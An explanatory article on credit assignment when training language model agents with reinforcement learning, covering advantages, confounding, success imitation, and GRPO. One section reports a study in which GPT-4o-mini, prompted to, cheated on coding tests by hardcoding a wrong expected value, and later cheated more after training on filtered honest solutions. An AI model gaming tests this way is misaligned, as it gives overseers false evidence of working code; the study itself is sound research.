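# Learning from observed outcomes and estimating counterfactual effects in training language model agents

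## What a training signal can say about an action

A language model agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. It writes some text, calls a tool such as a search engine or a code terminal, reads the result, and continues until it gives an answer or runs out of time. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update to the model's parameters makes some actions more likely and others less likely. The score usually comes once, at the end, and often records only whether the attempt succeeded. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a typical range of ten to more than a hundred steps per attempt and mentions one coding set-up in which agents averaged about 64.

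Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of those steps were responsible for the final score. Some methods learn from the observed outcome, either by imitating successful attempts or by giving every action the score of the whole attempt. Others estimate how each action changed the outcome, most directly by rerunning the task from some point in the middle with a different action.

### Success after a wasted query, failure after a good one

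Suppose a search agent has to find the birthplace of the director whose film won a certain festival prize in a certain year. On its first attempt, it pastes the whole question into the search tool and gets back general pages about film festivals. Two searches later, it happens to find an interview with the right director and answers correctly. On its second attempt, it first searches for the festival, the prize and the year, and the top result names the director. It then opens a page about another person with the same name and gives the wrong town.

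An update that uses only the two scores makes the pasted question more likely and the well-aimed query less likely, and both changes are wrong. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to training search agents on outcomes alone. Over many attempts the errors may cancel, since good queries should succeed more often than bad ones.

Both kinds of attempt are common. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on 830 questions over a fixed collection of documents, in which human annotators had marked the ones that contain enough information to derive each answer. Five of the agents had retrieved at least one of those documents in 36% to 48% of their failures, and the sixth, Kimi K2.6, had done so in 52%. Most searches added no new evidence. *QREF* (2026) reports that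 47% of the query batches issued by the search agent WebSailor had at least one defect, such as being too vague or repeating earlier queries, and that 86.3% of its complete attempts contained at least one defective batch. If the agent succeeds in more than 13.7% of its attempts, some of its successes must therefore include a defective batch.

Coding agents show the same pattern. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 attempts whose final code passed the tests and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", meaning that the agent retried blindly, repeatedly broke the code, skipped checks or worked in a confused order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the underlying model. These figures depend on a cut-off that the researchers chose and on how closely an attempt resembles other passing attempts at the same task. They measure how untidy an attempt was, but they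 don't show that a given step was useless, since a blind retry may have fixed the bug.

### State, policy and advantage

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final result (papers also call it a trajectory or a rollout). A turn is one model response within the episode, including its tool call or message. The outcome reward, R, is the score at the end of the episode, and here it is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

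The policy, written π, is the model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Language models normally sample their output from these probabilities, so the same agent in the same situation may issue different queries on different runs. The state, s, is everything that affects what happens next, including the visible text, the files on the machine, the condition of the tools and any relevant facts that the agent cannot see. Two episodes can therefore have identical transcripts but different states, for instance because a web page changed between them.

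Three quantities build on these terms:

- Q(s, a) is the expected result if the agent takes action a in state s and then carries on under its usual policy. With rewards of 0 and 1, it is simply the chance of success after that action.
- V(s) is the expected result in state s before the agent has chosen: the average of Q over the possible actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, the amount by which the action raises or lowers the expected result compared with the policy's usual choices.

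A small example makes them concrete. In one particular state the agent issues either a narrow query or a broad one, each with probability 0.5. Narrow queries lead to success 60% of the time and broad ones 40% of the time. So:

V = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5

A(narrow) = 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1

A(broad) = 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1

In a hundred episodes from this state, we would expect 30 successes and 20 failures after the narrow query, and 20 successes and 30 failures after the broad one. The narrow query is clearly better, but 40 of the hundred episodes pair it with failure or pair the broad query with success.

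The advantage of the narrow query is 0.1, while the gap between the two queries is 0.2, because the advantage compares the narrow query with the agent's usual mixture, half of which is already narrow queries. More generally, Zhang points out that an action has no single "credit" until we specify what it is compared with, the policy that follows it, the grader and how randomness is treated. For example, the broad query may become as good as the narrow one if training teaches the agent to sift long result lists well.

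### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The question "Did the narrow query help?" has several possible meanings, which *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey of causal methods by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), arranges on a ladder. The lowest rung, association, is about whether episodes with narrow queries succeed more often. The middle rung, intervention, is about how often the agent will succeed if it is made to issue a narrow query in this state. The top rung, the counterfactual, is about whether one past episode, in which the agent issued a broad query and failed, would have succeeded with a narrow one.

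The association between an action and an outcome can be very misleading about the action's effect. Kaddour and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if the treatments work equally well, the records will link the expensive ones with poor outcomes, because illness is a confounder, a common cause that influences both the prescription and the recovery.

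For agents, task difficulty is often a confounder. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with an 80% success rate, and half are hard, with a 20% success rate, regardless of which query the agent chooses. If the agent uses narrow queries on 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones, and broad queries on the rest, it will succeed 74% of the time after narrow queries and 26% of the time after broad ones. The success rates differ by 48 percentage points even though the choice of query has no effect.

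In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 episodes from 19 coding agents working on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed episodes were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. This is weak evidence for training agents to avoid long episodes, because hard tasks produce both long episodes and failures. When the researchers compared different agents on the same task, the relation reversed. Successful episodes averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6, and the successful ones were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that this comparison is also confounded, since a more capable agent may both work longer and succeed more. Neither comparison measures the effect of one more step for a given agent on a given task.

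The two-query example avoids confounding because the policy is always in the same state and picks the query at random, as a coin toss might assign patients in a medical trial. The 60% and the 40% are therefore effects as well as observed frequencies. Confounding can return if a trainer pools episodes from different states, or matches them on visible text that leaves out something important.

Q, V and A all belong on the middle rung. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) note in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that action values of this kind address what would happen if the agent took an action, not what would have happened in a past episode. Average outcomes are not enough to determine the latter. If all the luck in an episode is treated as a list of random draws fixed in advance, each query either succeeds or fails for any given list. The table shows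 two ways the lists could work out, both consistent with success rates of 60% and 40%.

| Result under the same random draws | Luck aligned | Luck opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Both queries succeed | 40% | 0% |
| Only the narrow query succeeds | 20% | 60% |
| Only the broad query succeeds | 0% | 40% |
| Neither succeeds | 40% | 0% |

If the agent issued the narrow query and failed, the broad query would certainly have failed too if luck is aligned, but certainly have succeeded if luck is opposed. Yet the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1 in both columns, and no number of reruns with fresh randomness would distinguish them. Answering the counterfactual question requires recovering the random draws behind the actual episode, changing the action, and working out the result with those same draws. Kaddour and colleagues describe this procedure for counterfactuals in general.

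Training usually depends on the middle rung, the average effect of taking an action. Chance events will differ the next time the agent faces a question, so a trainer wants the action that does better on average, regardless of how it would have turned out in one past case. Counterfactuals are more natural for explaining a particular failure. They can also help training indirectly, because comparing two actions under the same chance events can give a less noisy estimate of the average effect.

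Much of the literature uses "counterfactual" for both interventional and counterfactual questions. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) resamples one step of a failed episode, lets the agent continue with fresh randomness, and calls the results counterfactual trajectories. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, uses "intervention-based counterfactual attribution" for methods that delete or replace an event, re-execute the rest and compare the results. Surio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a rerun with independent randomness is interventional and only one that keeps the original random draws is counterfactual. The looser usage does little harm as long as the reader checks whether a paper's reruns kept the original draws.

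### Luck from the environment and luck from the model

Some of what happens after an action has nothing to do with the action. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, begin with two people who each buy a lottery ticket, one of whom wins. Both chose numbers, and both choices had the same expected value; the draw did the rest. Pan and Schölkopf treat the environment as if it were a second player, "nature", whose moves also raise or lower the expected result. With a single reward at the end, their accounting takes this form:

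R = V at the start + the sum of the agent's advantages + the sum of nature's contributions

The identity is exact for every episode. In the two-query example, a success after the narrow query breaks down as 1 = 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4, where 0.5 is the average, 0.1 comes from the query, and 0.4 comes from everything after it. A failure after the same query is 0 = 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.6. The later events therefore count four to six times as much as the query we are trying to judge, which is the basic reason we learn so little from single episodes.

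Those later events come from the environment and from the model's own later sampling. In the environment, a website may time out, a search index may change, or a simulated customer may reply differently. The model's sampling determines which follow-up query it issues, whether it stops too early and how it words the answer. All of these events are luck relative to the first query, but each later choice the model makes is also an action with its own advantage at the turn where it happens. In the failed film episode, the agent made a mistake when it opened the wrong director's page, but that mistake was bad luck relative to the first query.

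How much luck comes from each source depends on the set-up. In the search training that Surio and colleagues study, the document collection, the retriever and the grader are all deterministic, so all the luck comes from the model's sampling. For an agent on the live web, luck comes from both the model's sampling and the environment.

Hidden facts complicate this a little. Mesnard and colleagues describe Alice, a beginner at football who plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan, whom she doesn't know, is excellent. Megan's skill was fixed before the game, so strictly it is part of the state. But Alice could not see it, so to her the win looks the same as good luck. If she learns from the result alone, she will repeat her mistakes.

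*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests learning methods on this distinction, using a small artificial task with no language model. The agent makes 100 choices, and an early one sends it down one of two branches. On the skill branch, the final choice decides whether it earns the reward. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides whether it gets a reward near the start. Half of the episodes on the luck branch therefore earn a reward, but no choice after the branching has any effect on it. Agents trained with methods that could not carry credit back across the long delay learned to take the luck branch, although its expected reward is half that of the skill branch under good play.

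Turning off the model's random sampling does not remove the luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran the same coding agent ten times under identical settings, and the share of tasks solved ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Each figure is an average over a set of tasks, which already cancels much of the luck in single episodes. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always pick its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), did not reduce the spread for any agent and increased it for some. Shah attributes such variation to rounding errors in hosted services, which depend on the order of the arithmetic and so change with the number of requests the service processes together. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed replayed its episodes exactly.

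## Imitating the episodes that succeeded

The simplest way to train an agent on its outcomes is to keep the episodes that succeeded and teach the model to act the same way again. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model attempts each task several times.
2. A verifier (a test suite, a grader or a fixed rule) scores the attempts, and the trainer discards the failures.
3. The trainer fine-tunes the model on the remaining episodes, adjusting its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the actions it took in them.
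4. The updated model attempts the tasks again, and the cycle repeats.

This is success imitation, which has many names. Rejection sampling with fine-tuning, also known as RAFT, follows the four steps unchanged. STaR, a method for teaching models to reason, makes only one attempt at each problem and retrains the original model in every round instead of continuing from the latest one (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*). For difficult problems, STaR also puts the correct answer in the prompt and has the model write reasoning that leads to it.

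Decision Transformers look different because they also train on the failed episodes. During training, the model is given the score each episode eventually earned, and it learns which actions tend to accompany which scores. After training, the user asks for a high score, and the model takes the actions that usually accompanied high scores. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) treats all of these as one method whose target is to act as the old policy did in the episodes that succeeded.

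### How one round changes the policy

In symbols, step 3 maximises the sum of log π(a | s) over every state and action in the successful episodes. With unlimited episodes and a model flexible enough to fit them perfectly, the best policy by this measure takes each action exactly as often as the successful episodes did in the same state. Bayes' rule gives that frequency:

P(a | s, success) = P(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

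On the right, the first factor is the old policy, the second is Q, and the denominator is V. So:

new π(a | s) = old π(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

The trainer never has to estimate Q or V. Better actions simply turn up in more of the surviving episodes.

In the two-query example, the agent issues the narrow query half the time, with Q = 0.6 and V = 0.5, so the query's new probability is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.6. Counting episodes gives the same answer, since the trainer keeps 50 successes from a hundred episodes and 30 of them follow the narrow query. Training raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

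Each further exact round multiplies the odds of the narrow query by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The agent issues it 69% of the time after two rounds, 88% after five and 98% after ten, while its chance of success rises towards the maximum of 0.6. The multiplier stays constant here because the example has only one decision. In a longer episode, each round changes the agent's behaviour at every turn, so the Q of an early action shifts as the agent gets better or worse at later turns.

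The formula also limits how much an action's probability can grow in a single round. Since Q cannot exceed 1, the probability can grow by a factor of at most 1/V. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time could in principle make a very good action twenty times as likely in one round, but an agent that succeeds 80% of the time can make it at most 1.25 times as likely. An action that the old policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

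### Why the improvement is reliable but often small

Russo proves that an exact round never lowers the chance of success from any state. The proof shows that success imitation is a trust-region method. Such methods use episodes from the old policy to predict how much a change of policy would help. The prediction becomes unreliable as the new policy moves away from the old one, so these methods choose the policy with the best predicted improvement within a limited distance of the old policy.

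For success imitation, the relevant distance is the chi-squared divergence, which in a given state is:

χ² = the sum over actions of (new π − old π)² / old π

Dividing by the old probability makes it expensive to raise actions that the old policy rarely took. The limit on the distance is a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

I(s) = the sum over actions of old π(a | s) × (A(s, a) / V(s))²

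Action-influence is large when the agent's random choice between actions strongly affects its success. It is zero when the agent always does the same thing, or when everything it might do works equally well. The old policy and the task determine the limit on how far the new policy can move from the old one, whereas in better-known trust-region methods, such as TRPO, an engineer chooses the limit by hand. The method limits the total distance between the two policies across an episode, weighting each state by how often successful episodes pass through it.

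Russo's other main result is that three quantities are equal in every state: the action-influence, the distance the policy moves, and the average advantage of the new policy's choices as a fraction of V. In the two-query example all three come to 0.04:

- Action-influence is (0.1 / 0.5)² = 0.04 for both queries, and so also on average.
- The distance is 0.1² / 0.5 + 0.1² / 0.5 = 0.04.
- Success rises by 0.02 from a base of 0.50, which is 4%.

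The equality follows from the Bayes formula, which changes each action's probability by the fraction A/V. Averaging the square of that fraction over the old policy gives both the distance and the action-influence. Averaging A over the new policy and dividing by V gives the same value.

So the smaller the gain, the less the policy moves. Russo illustrates this with a slot machine that has two arms, one paying out 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. A player who starts by pulling them equally often will, after one exact round, pull the better arm 50.5% of the time. This raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the way to the 0.505 the player would get by always pulling the better arm. It takes about 230 such rounds before the player chooses the better arm 99% of the time.

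Many decisions in a long agent episode probably resemble the slot machine more than the two-query example. The small gains add up, since the relative improvement for a whole episode is, to a first approximation, the sum of the action-influence over the states it passes through. But fifty decisions like the slot machine's would raise the success rate by only about 0.5% of its starting value.

The three-way equality suggests that a trainer can check how much a round achieved by comparing the old and new models' action probabilities in the states that successful episodes visited. This requires no new episodes or grading. If the two models barely differ, the round achieved little. A large difference is less reliable evidence of improvement, because a real model may also change by overfitting to a small set of episodes. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in realistic training.

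### What "exact" assumes

The guarantee applies to an ideal version of the procedure. Apart from one error bound, Russo does not analyse limited data, imperfect fitting or the quirks of large-scale training.

Limited data matters most when the actions have similar success rates. With 50 successful episodes from the two-query example, there is about a 6% chance that fewer than half contain the narrow query, which would make the round push the policy in the wrong direction. For the slot machine, the chance of a push in the wrong direction is still about 16% with 10,000 successes. The guarantee also assumes that the successes come from the policy the trainer wants to improve, that the verifier uses the right criterion for success, and that the model can adjust its behaviour in each state without changing it in others.

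Russo's error bound applies when the model fits the successful episodes imperfectly, and it accounts for luck in the environment. Suppose a website times out on half of all visits and the agent usually fails when it does. Successful episodes will then come mostly from visits where the site loaded, so the model gets many examples of what to do next and few of how to recover from a timeout. After training, it will still meet timeouts on half of its visits. In the bound, the possible loss grows with the mismatch between the states in the successful episodes and the states the new policy will meet. This mismatch disappears when the environment is deterministic, as it is when a model writes an answer without tools, but it remains for agents on the live web.

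An earlier result seems to contradict the guarantee. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) prove that imitating outcomes can make a policy worse, and that repeating the procedure can make it worse every time. They study agents that pursue many goals and learn by hindsight relabelling, in which the trainer labels each episode with whatever goal it reached and treats it as a success for that goal, even if the agent was pursuing a different one.

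Suppose users ask an agent for a film's director half the time and for its composer the other half. The agent can open page 1, which leads it to the director 60% of the time and to the composer 40%, or page 2, which does the reverse. It already opens the better page for each request 95% of the time, so it succeeds in 59% of episodes. Relabelling pools all the episodes, and the two pages are equally common in the pool. Of the pooled episodes that ended with the director's name, 60% opened page 1. The retrained agent therefore opens page 1 for only 60% of director requests, and its success rate falls to 52%.

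If the trainer keeps only the episodes that found what the user asked for, the agent's use of page 1 for director questions rises instead, from 95% to about 97%. Eysenbach and colleagues explain the difference by splitting relabelling into two steps. The first averages the agent's behaviour across all its goals, and the second multiplies the average by Q, much as in the Bayes formula above. The second step always helps, but the first can hurt more than the second helps, and in their illustration the net effect is a 13% loss.

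The two theorems are compatible because Russo assumes a single definition of success and compares the new policy with the one that produced the episodes, while Eysenbach and colleagues allow many goals and compare the new policy for each goal with the old policy for that goal. They also show that when the user cares about a single outcome and the agent pursues it in every episode, the averaging disappears and exact repeated updates reach the best policy. For language model agents, the guarantee carries over when the verifier checks the task in the prompt, but it may not when a trainer reuses failed episodes by rewriting the prompt to match what the agent did.

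How much this matters in practice depends on the mix of goals. Eysenbach and colleagues tested a correction that trains a second model to predict the agent's actions without the goal as an input, then uses those predictions to divide out the agent's average behaviour across goals. The median improvement was only 3% on a standard set of simulated goal-reaching tasks, but it rose to 149% when they skewed the tasks towards certain actions and 62% when they skewed them towards certain goals. These tasks didn't involve language models, but the requests users send to language models are also rarely spread evenly.

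### Keeping only the highest scores

The outcomes discussed so far have been either success or failure, but many tasks have graded scores, such as the share of tests a program passes. The trainer then has to decide which episodes count as successes. Keeping only the highest-scoring ones can give very poor results.

For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe action that always scores 8 and a gamble that scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. Only the gamble can score 10, so a policy trained to imitate only the episodes that scored 10 will always gamble. Later rounds cannot correct this, because the agent no longer takes the safe action. More data would not help either, because every episode that scored 10 would still be a gamble.

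The table shows three ways of choosing the episodes. The agent begins by taking each action half the time, so it initially averages 4.5.

| Episodes the trainer keeps | Safe action after one exact round | New average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that scored 10 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Those that scored 8 or more | 91% | 7.4 |
| Each one with probability score ÷ 10 | 89% | 7.2 |

The last rule, from Russo's paper, turns a graded score into a random success or failure, with the probability of success proportional to the score. The overall chance of success then rises and falls with the average score, so all the guarantees for binary outcomes apply to the average score too. They don't carry over in this way with a cut-off, because it replaces the real objective with the chance of reaching the cut-off.

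A well-placed cut-off can still do slightly better than the faithful rule, as the second row shows. Russo finds the same in a simulation with 100 actions, 99 of which have erratic scores averaging 0.5 while one reliably scores about 0.9. Raising the cut-off at first separates the reliable action from the rest more sharply, and the agent improves faster. Once the cut-off is too high for the reliable action to reach, only erratic actions pass it, and training makes the agent worse. The right cut-off depends on how each action's scores vary, which the trainer usually doesn't know.

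This problem also arose in work on Decision Transformers, which predict actions from a desired score. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) argued in *You Can't Count on Luck* that such models will fail to distinguish lucky choices from good ones. The standard benchmarks of the time had hidden the problem because most were deterministic or nearly so. In a deterministic environment, an action sequence that once earned a high score will earn it again.

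The paper introduces three tasks with random elements. In the first, one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A Decision Transformer given a target score of 1 sometimes chose the second action, and its average score was about −0.02. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, the Decision Transformer scored at most 0.57 out of 1, while an established method that estimates action values scored 0.70. Increasing the training data twentyfold, to 5 million moves, made no difference to the Decision Transformer's score. The third task was Connect Four against an erratic opponent. The paper gives the Decision Transformer's best average there as 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another.

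To fix this, Paster and colleagues proposed grouping episodes by how the agent behaved and labelling each episode with its group's average score instead of its own. The groups are formed so that they reveal nothing about the environment's random moves. In the example above, all the gambles would be labelled 1 and all the safe episodes 8, so a user who asked for 8 would get the safe action. The method scored 1.0 on the gambling task and 0.81 on 2048.

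Russo's theorem suggests that these results reflect two different problems. The gambling task has graded scores, and imitation there selects an action that is bad on average. The 2048 task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a certain tile and 0 otherwise, so imitating the wins should not make the policy worse than the policy that generated the data. The 2048 result is more likely due to one round of imitation changing the policy too little to reach the best play.

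### What the failures would have added

Success imitation discards every failed episode, which on difficult tasks means most of them. A task that the agent never solves contributes nothing, and most of the remaining episodes come from easy tasks. In the earlier example of questions that are half easy (80% success) and half hard (20%), four-fifths of the kept episodes would come from the easy half. This imbalance is harmless in the exact theory, where the model fits every state perfectly, but with limited training the model mostly practices tasks it can already do fairly well.

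Xiong and colleagues measured how much discarding failures hurts accuracy by training two small open models on mathematics problems. They compared RAFT with several policy gradient methods, which also learn from failed attempts by making those responses less likely. The table gives the average accuracy on three sets of test problems. RAFT++ is their improved version of RAFT. It corrects for reusing the same batch of responses over several updates and caps the size of each change. Reinforce is the simplest policy gradient method, and GRPO is a popular one that compares each response with others to the same problem.

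| Method | Learns from failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Imitating successes accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The final gap between RAFT++ and GRPO is 0.2 points on one model and 0.8 on the other, small enough that a different random seed might change it.

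The two methods differed more during training. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, then slowed sharply after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, the entropy of the model trained with RAFT++, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell much faster than it did with GRPO. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a model trained only on successes soon stops trying different approaches and so stops finding better ones. When they tested this by loosening the cap on how far one update could raise the probability of a token, the model's choices stayed varied for longer and its later results improved, which supports their explanation.

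Chance alone could produce some of this narrowing. Suppose two approaches to a problem work equally well. An exact round would leave their probabilities unchanged, but in a handful of sampled successes one approach will happen to appear more often, and the model will shift towards it. These shifts accumulate over rounds, and an approach that drops out of the samples has little chance of coming back. Russo raises the related worry that repeatedly imitating successes has no built-in exploration and could stall on a poor policy.

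Including failures does not always improve results. Plain Reinforce did worse than RAFT on the LLaMA model. Xiong and colleagues removed parts of the training data to find out why, and the biggest gain came from dropping problems on which every sampled response was wrong. On such a problem, the update makes all the sampled responses less likely without indicating what to do instead. Failures were more useful when another response to the same problem succeeded.

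All of these experiments used mathematics problems that the model answered in one response, without tools. Discarding failures might hurt agent training more, since long tasks produce fewer successes, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Traits that come along with success

If the wasted first search in the film example has no effect on the outcome, then Q equals V and the formula leaves the search's probability unchanged. Imitating successful episodes removes habits that cause failure but doesn't tend to remove harmless ones, so a model trained on untidy code that passes its tests will keep writing untidy code.

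The "old π" in the formula is whichever policy produced the episodes. If that isn't the policy being trained, imitating the successful episodes can change how often the model does things that have no effect on success. Suppose a model mentions the grader in its reasoning in 5% of episodes, a special prompt raises this to 30%, and the mention has no effect on success. If the trainer collects successful episodes with the special prompt, then removes the prompt and trains the model on them, the model will learn to mention the grader 30% of the time. The filter cannot prevent this, because it selects episodes only by their outcome.

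Azarbal and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this form in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the incorrect expected value for that one input. They told the model in the prompt to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated in 28% of its responses.

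They then kept only honest solutions. An automatic judge filtered the responses, and one researcher searched the remaining data for signs of cheating and removed two or three cases that the judge had missed, leaving 146 examples. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these without the instruction to cheat. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated more than it had before training, although every training example ended honestly. When they kept the instruction in the training prompt, cheating fell.

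The reasoning before each answer probably passed on the tendency to cheat. Half of the honest responses mentioned the test cases, 32% included an intention to pass them and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. Fine-tuning without the instruction in the prompt taught the model to reason about the tests unprompted, which sometimes led to cheating on new problems. Another possible explanation is that a model picks up traits from data written by another copy of the same model, even when the text shows no sign of them. To test this, the researchers trained other models on the same responses. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often. In every model, however, leaving out the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it in, so this second explanation cannot easily account for the whole effect.

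The evidence is limited because the training set was tiny and the researchers confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They did not train on the final code alone, with the reasoning removed, which would have been the most informative comparison. If cheating still rose after that training, the explanation above would be wrong or incomplete. They also say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat on tests.

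But the conditions that produced the effect are common. Developers often collect successes using detailed prompts that they later remove, or from a stronger model that a weaker one then imitates. STaR similarly shows the model the correct answer, then trains it on the resulting reasoning as if it had worked the answer out unaided. A model that already knows the answer can reach it through a weak argument, and a filter that checks only the conclusion will keep that argument.

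The mix of tasks can also spread traits, even without any change of prompt. Most successes come from easy tasks, which tend to take fewer steps, so a model that carried habits from one task to another could learn to stop early on hard problems too.

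## Rewarding every action with the result of the whole episode

Success imitation discards failed episodes. The main alternative keeps them and gives every action in an episode the same learning signal, positive if the episode went better than expected and negative if it went worse. Whole-episode credit causes the errors described in the film example. These errors cancel on average, but that may take a great many episodes.

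### REINFORCE and GRPO

The simplest method of this kind is REINFORCE. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, give its update in this form:

update = the average over episodes of the sum over turns of (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make action a more likely in state s. The baseline, b, is a number that does not depend on the action. If b is 0 and rewards are 0 or 1, failed episodes contribute nothing, and the update is a small step of success imitation. If b is between 0 and 1, the update still makes the actions in successful episodes more likely, but it also makes the actions in failed episodes less likely.

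*Group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, gets its baseline by comparing attempts at the same task. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems. Earlier systems mostly used PPO, which trains a critic, a second model that predicts the result from intermediate states. GRPO drops the critic, samples a group of episodes for each task, and uses their average reward as b. Many versions also divide the result by the group's standard deviation. For groups of eight episodes, the signals are:

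| Successes in the group | Success | Failure | Success, after dividing | Failure, after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +0.625 | −0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

In the group with three successes, every token the model wrote in a successful episode gets +1.29, and every token it wrote in a failed episode gets −0.77, regardless of what the token contributed.

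Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies all the signals in a group by the same factor, so it changes how much each task counts but not how two actions on the same task compare. It raises the total push from a group with one success from 44% to 66% of the push from a group with four. In large groups, the division amounts to maximising the average of 2 arcsin(√p), where p is a task's success rate, instead of the average of p. A gain of one percentage point then counts about 1.5 times as much on a task the agent solves one time in eight as on a task it solves half the time.

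When all eight episodes succeed or all eight fail, the standard deviation and every signal are zero. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a tool-using mathematics agent, adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

Some versions, including the one in *AgentMath*, also divide each episode's contribution by its length. A failed episode of 4,000 tokens then lowers the probability of each token half as strongly as a failed episode of 2,000. This unintentionally favors long failures and short successes.

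### Why sampling from the policy is an experiment

Whole-episode credit estimates the effects of actions, not just correlations, from observed outcomes without rerunning episodes, because the model chooses its actions at random.

The proof has three steps:

1. In state s, the model draws its action using the probabilities π(a | s) and random numbers that have nothing to do with anything else affecting the result. The episodes in which it draws action a are therefore a fair sample of what happens after a in that state, and their average reward is Q(s, a).
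2. If the trainer subtracts V(s) from each reward, the average becomes Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the advantage.
3. If the trainer subtracts some other baseline b, the average becomes A(s, a) + V(s) − b. The extra amount, V(s) − b, is the same for every action in the state, and an equal push on every action cancels out. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the sum over actions of π(a | s) × ∇ log π(a | s) is the gradient of a constant, which is zero.

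In the two-query example, a baseline of 0.3 would give narrow queries an average signal of +0.3 and broad ones +0.1. Both signals are positive, but the two probabilities cannot both rise. On average, the narrow query's probability rises and the broad one's falls by exactly as much as with the correct baseline of 0.5. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward of a single episode as an "unbiased but high-variance" estimate of Q.

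GRPO's baseline breaks the rule slightly, because the group average includes the episode's own reward. In a group of eight, this shrinks the average update by an eighth without changing its direction. With pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation also changes only the size of each task's average update.

By the same argument, task difficulty does not bias the update, although it earlier made narrow queries look 48 percentage points better than broad ones when the choice had no effect. GRPO compares attempts at an easy question with a baseline of about 0.8 and attempts at a hard one with a baseline of about 0.2, so narrow and broad queries both get an average advantage of zero on each kind of question. Even a single baseline of 0.5 for all questions would give the right update on average, though a noisier one.

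### Conditions, and what stale data does

The proof holds only if the trainer evaluates π(a | s) using everything that influenced the choice. In Zhang's example of what can go wrong otherwise, a hidden coin determines the agent's action, and every recorded episode succeeds. The records are equally consistent with the action raising the chance of success by 50 percentage points and with the action lowering it by 50. A trainer can miss such an influence by using logs from people or other agents who knew things that the logs leave out, or by removing part of the prompt before training.

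An agent that samples its actions from the context it sees cannot make them depend on a coin flip it doesn't see. If the agent sees the full state, its training signals average to the effect of the action in that state. If some facts are hidden from both the agent and the trainer, the signals average to the action's effect across the possible hidden facts, which is still the right quantity to learn from for an agent that cannot tell those cases apart.

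The episodes must also come from the current policy. Suppose the agent issues the narrow query 80% of the time, but its training episodes come from an older version that issued it 50% of the time. Of the successes in the old episodes, 60% follow a narrow query. With a baseline of 0, training on these episodes lowers the agent's rate of narrow queries from 80% towards 60%, even though the narrow query succeeds more often. Fresh episodes with the same baseline would have raised the rate.

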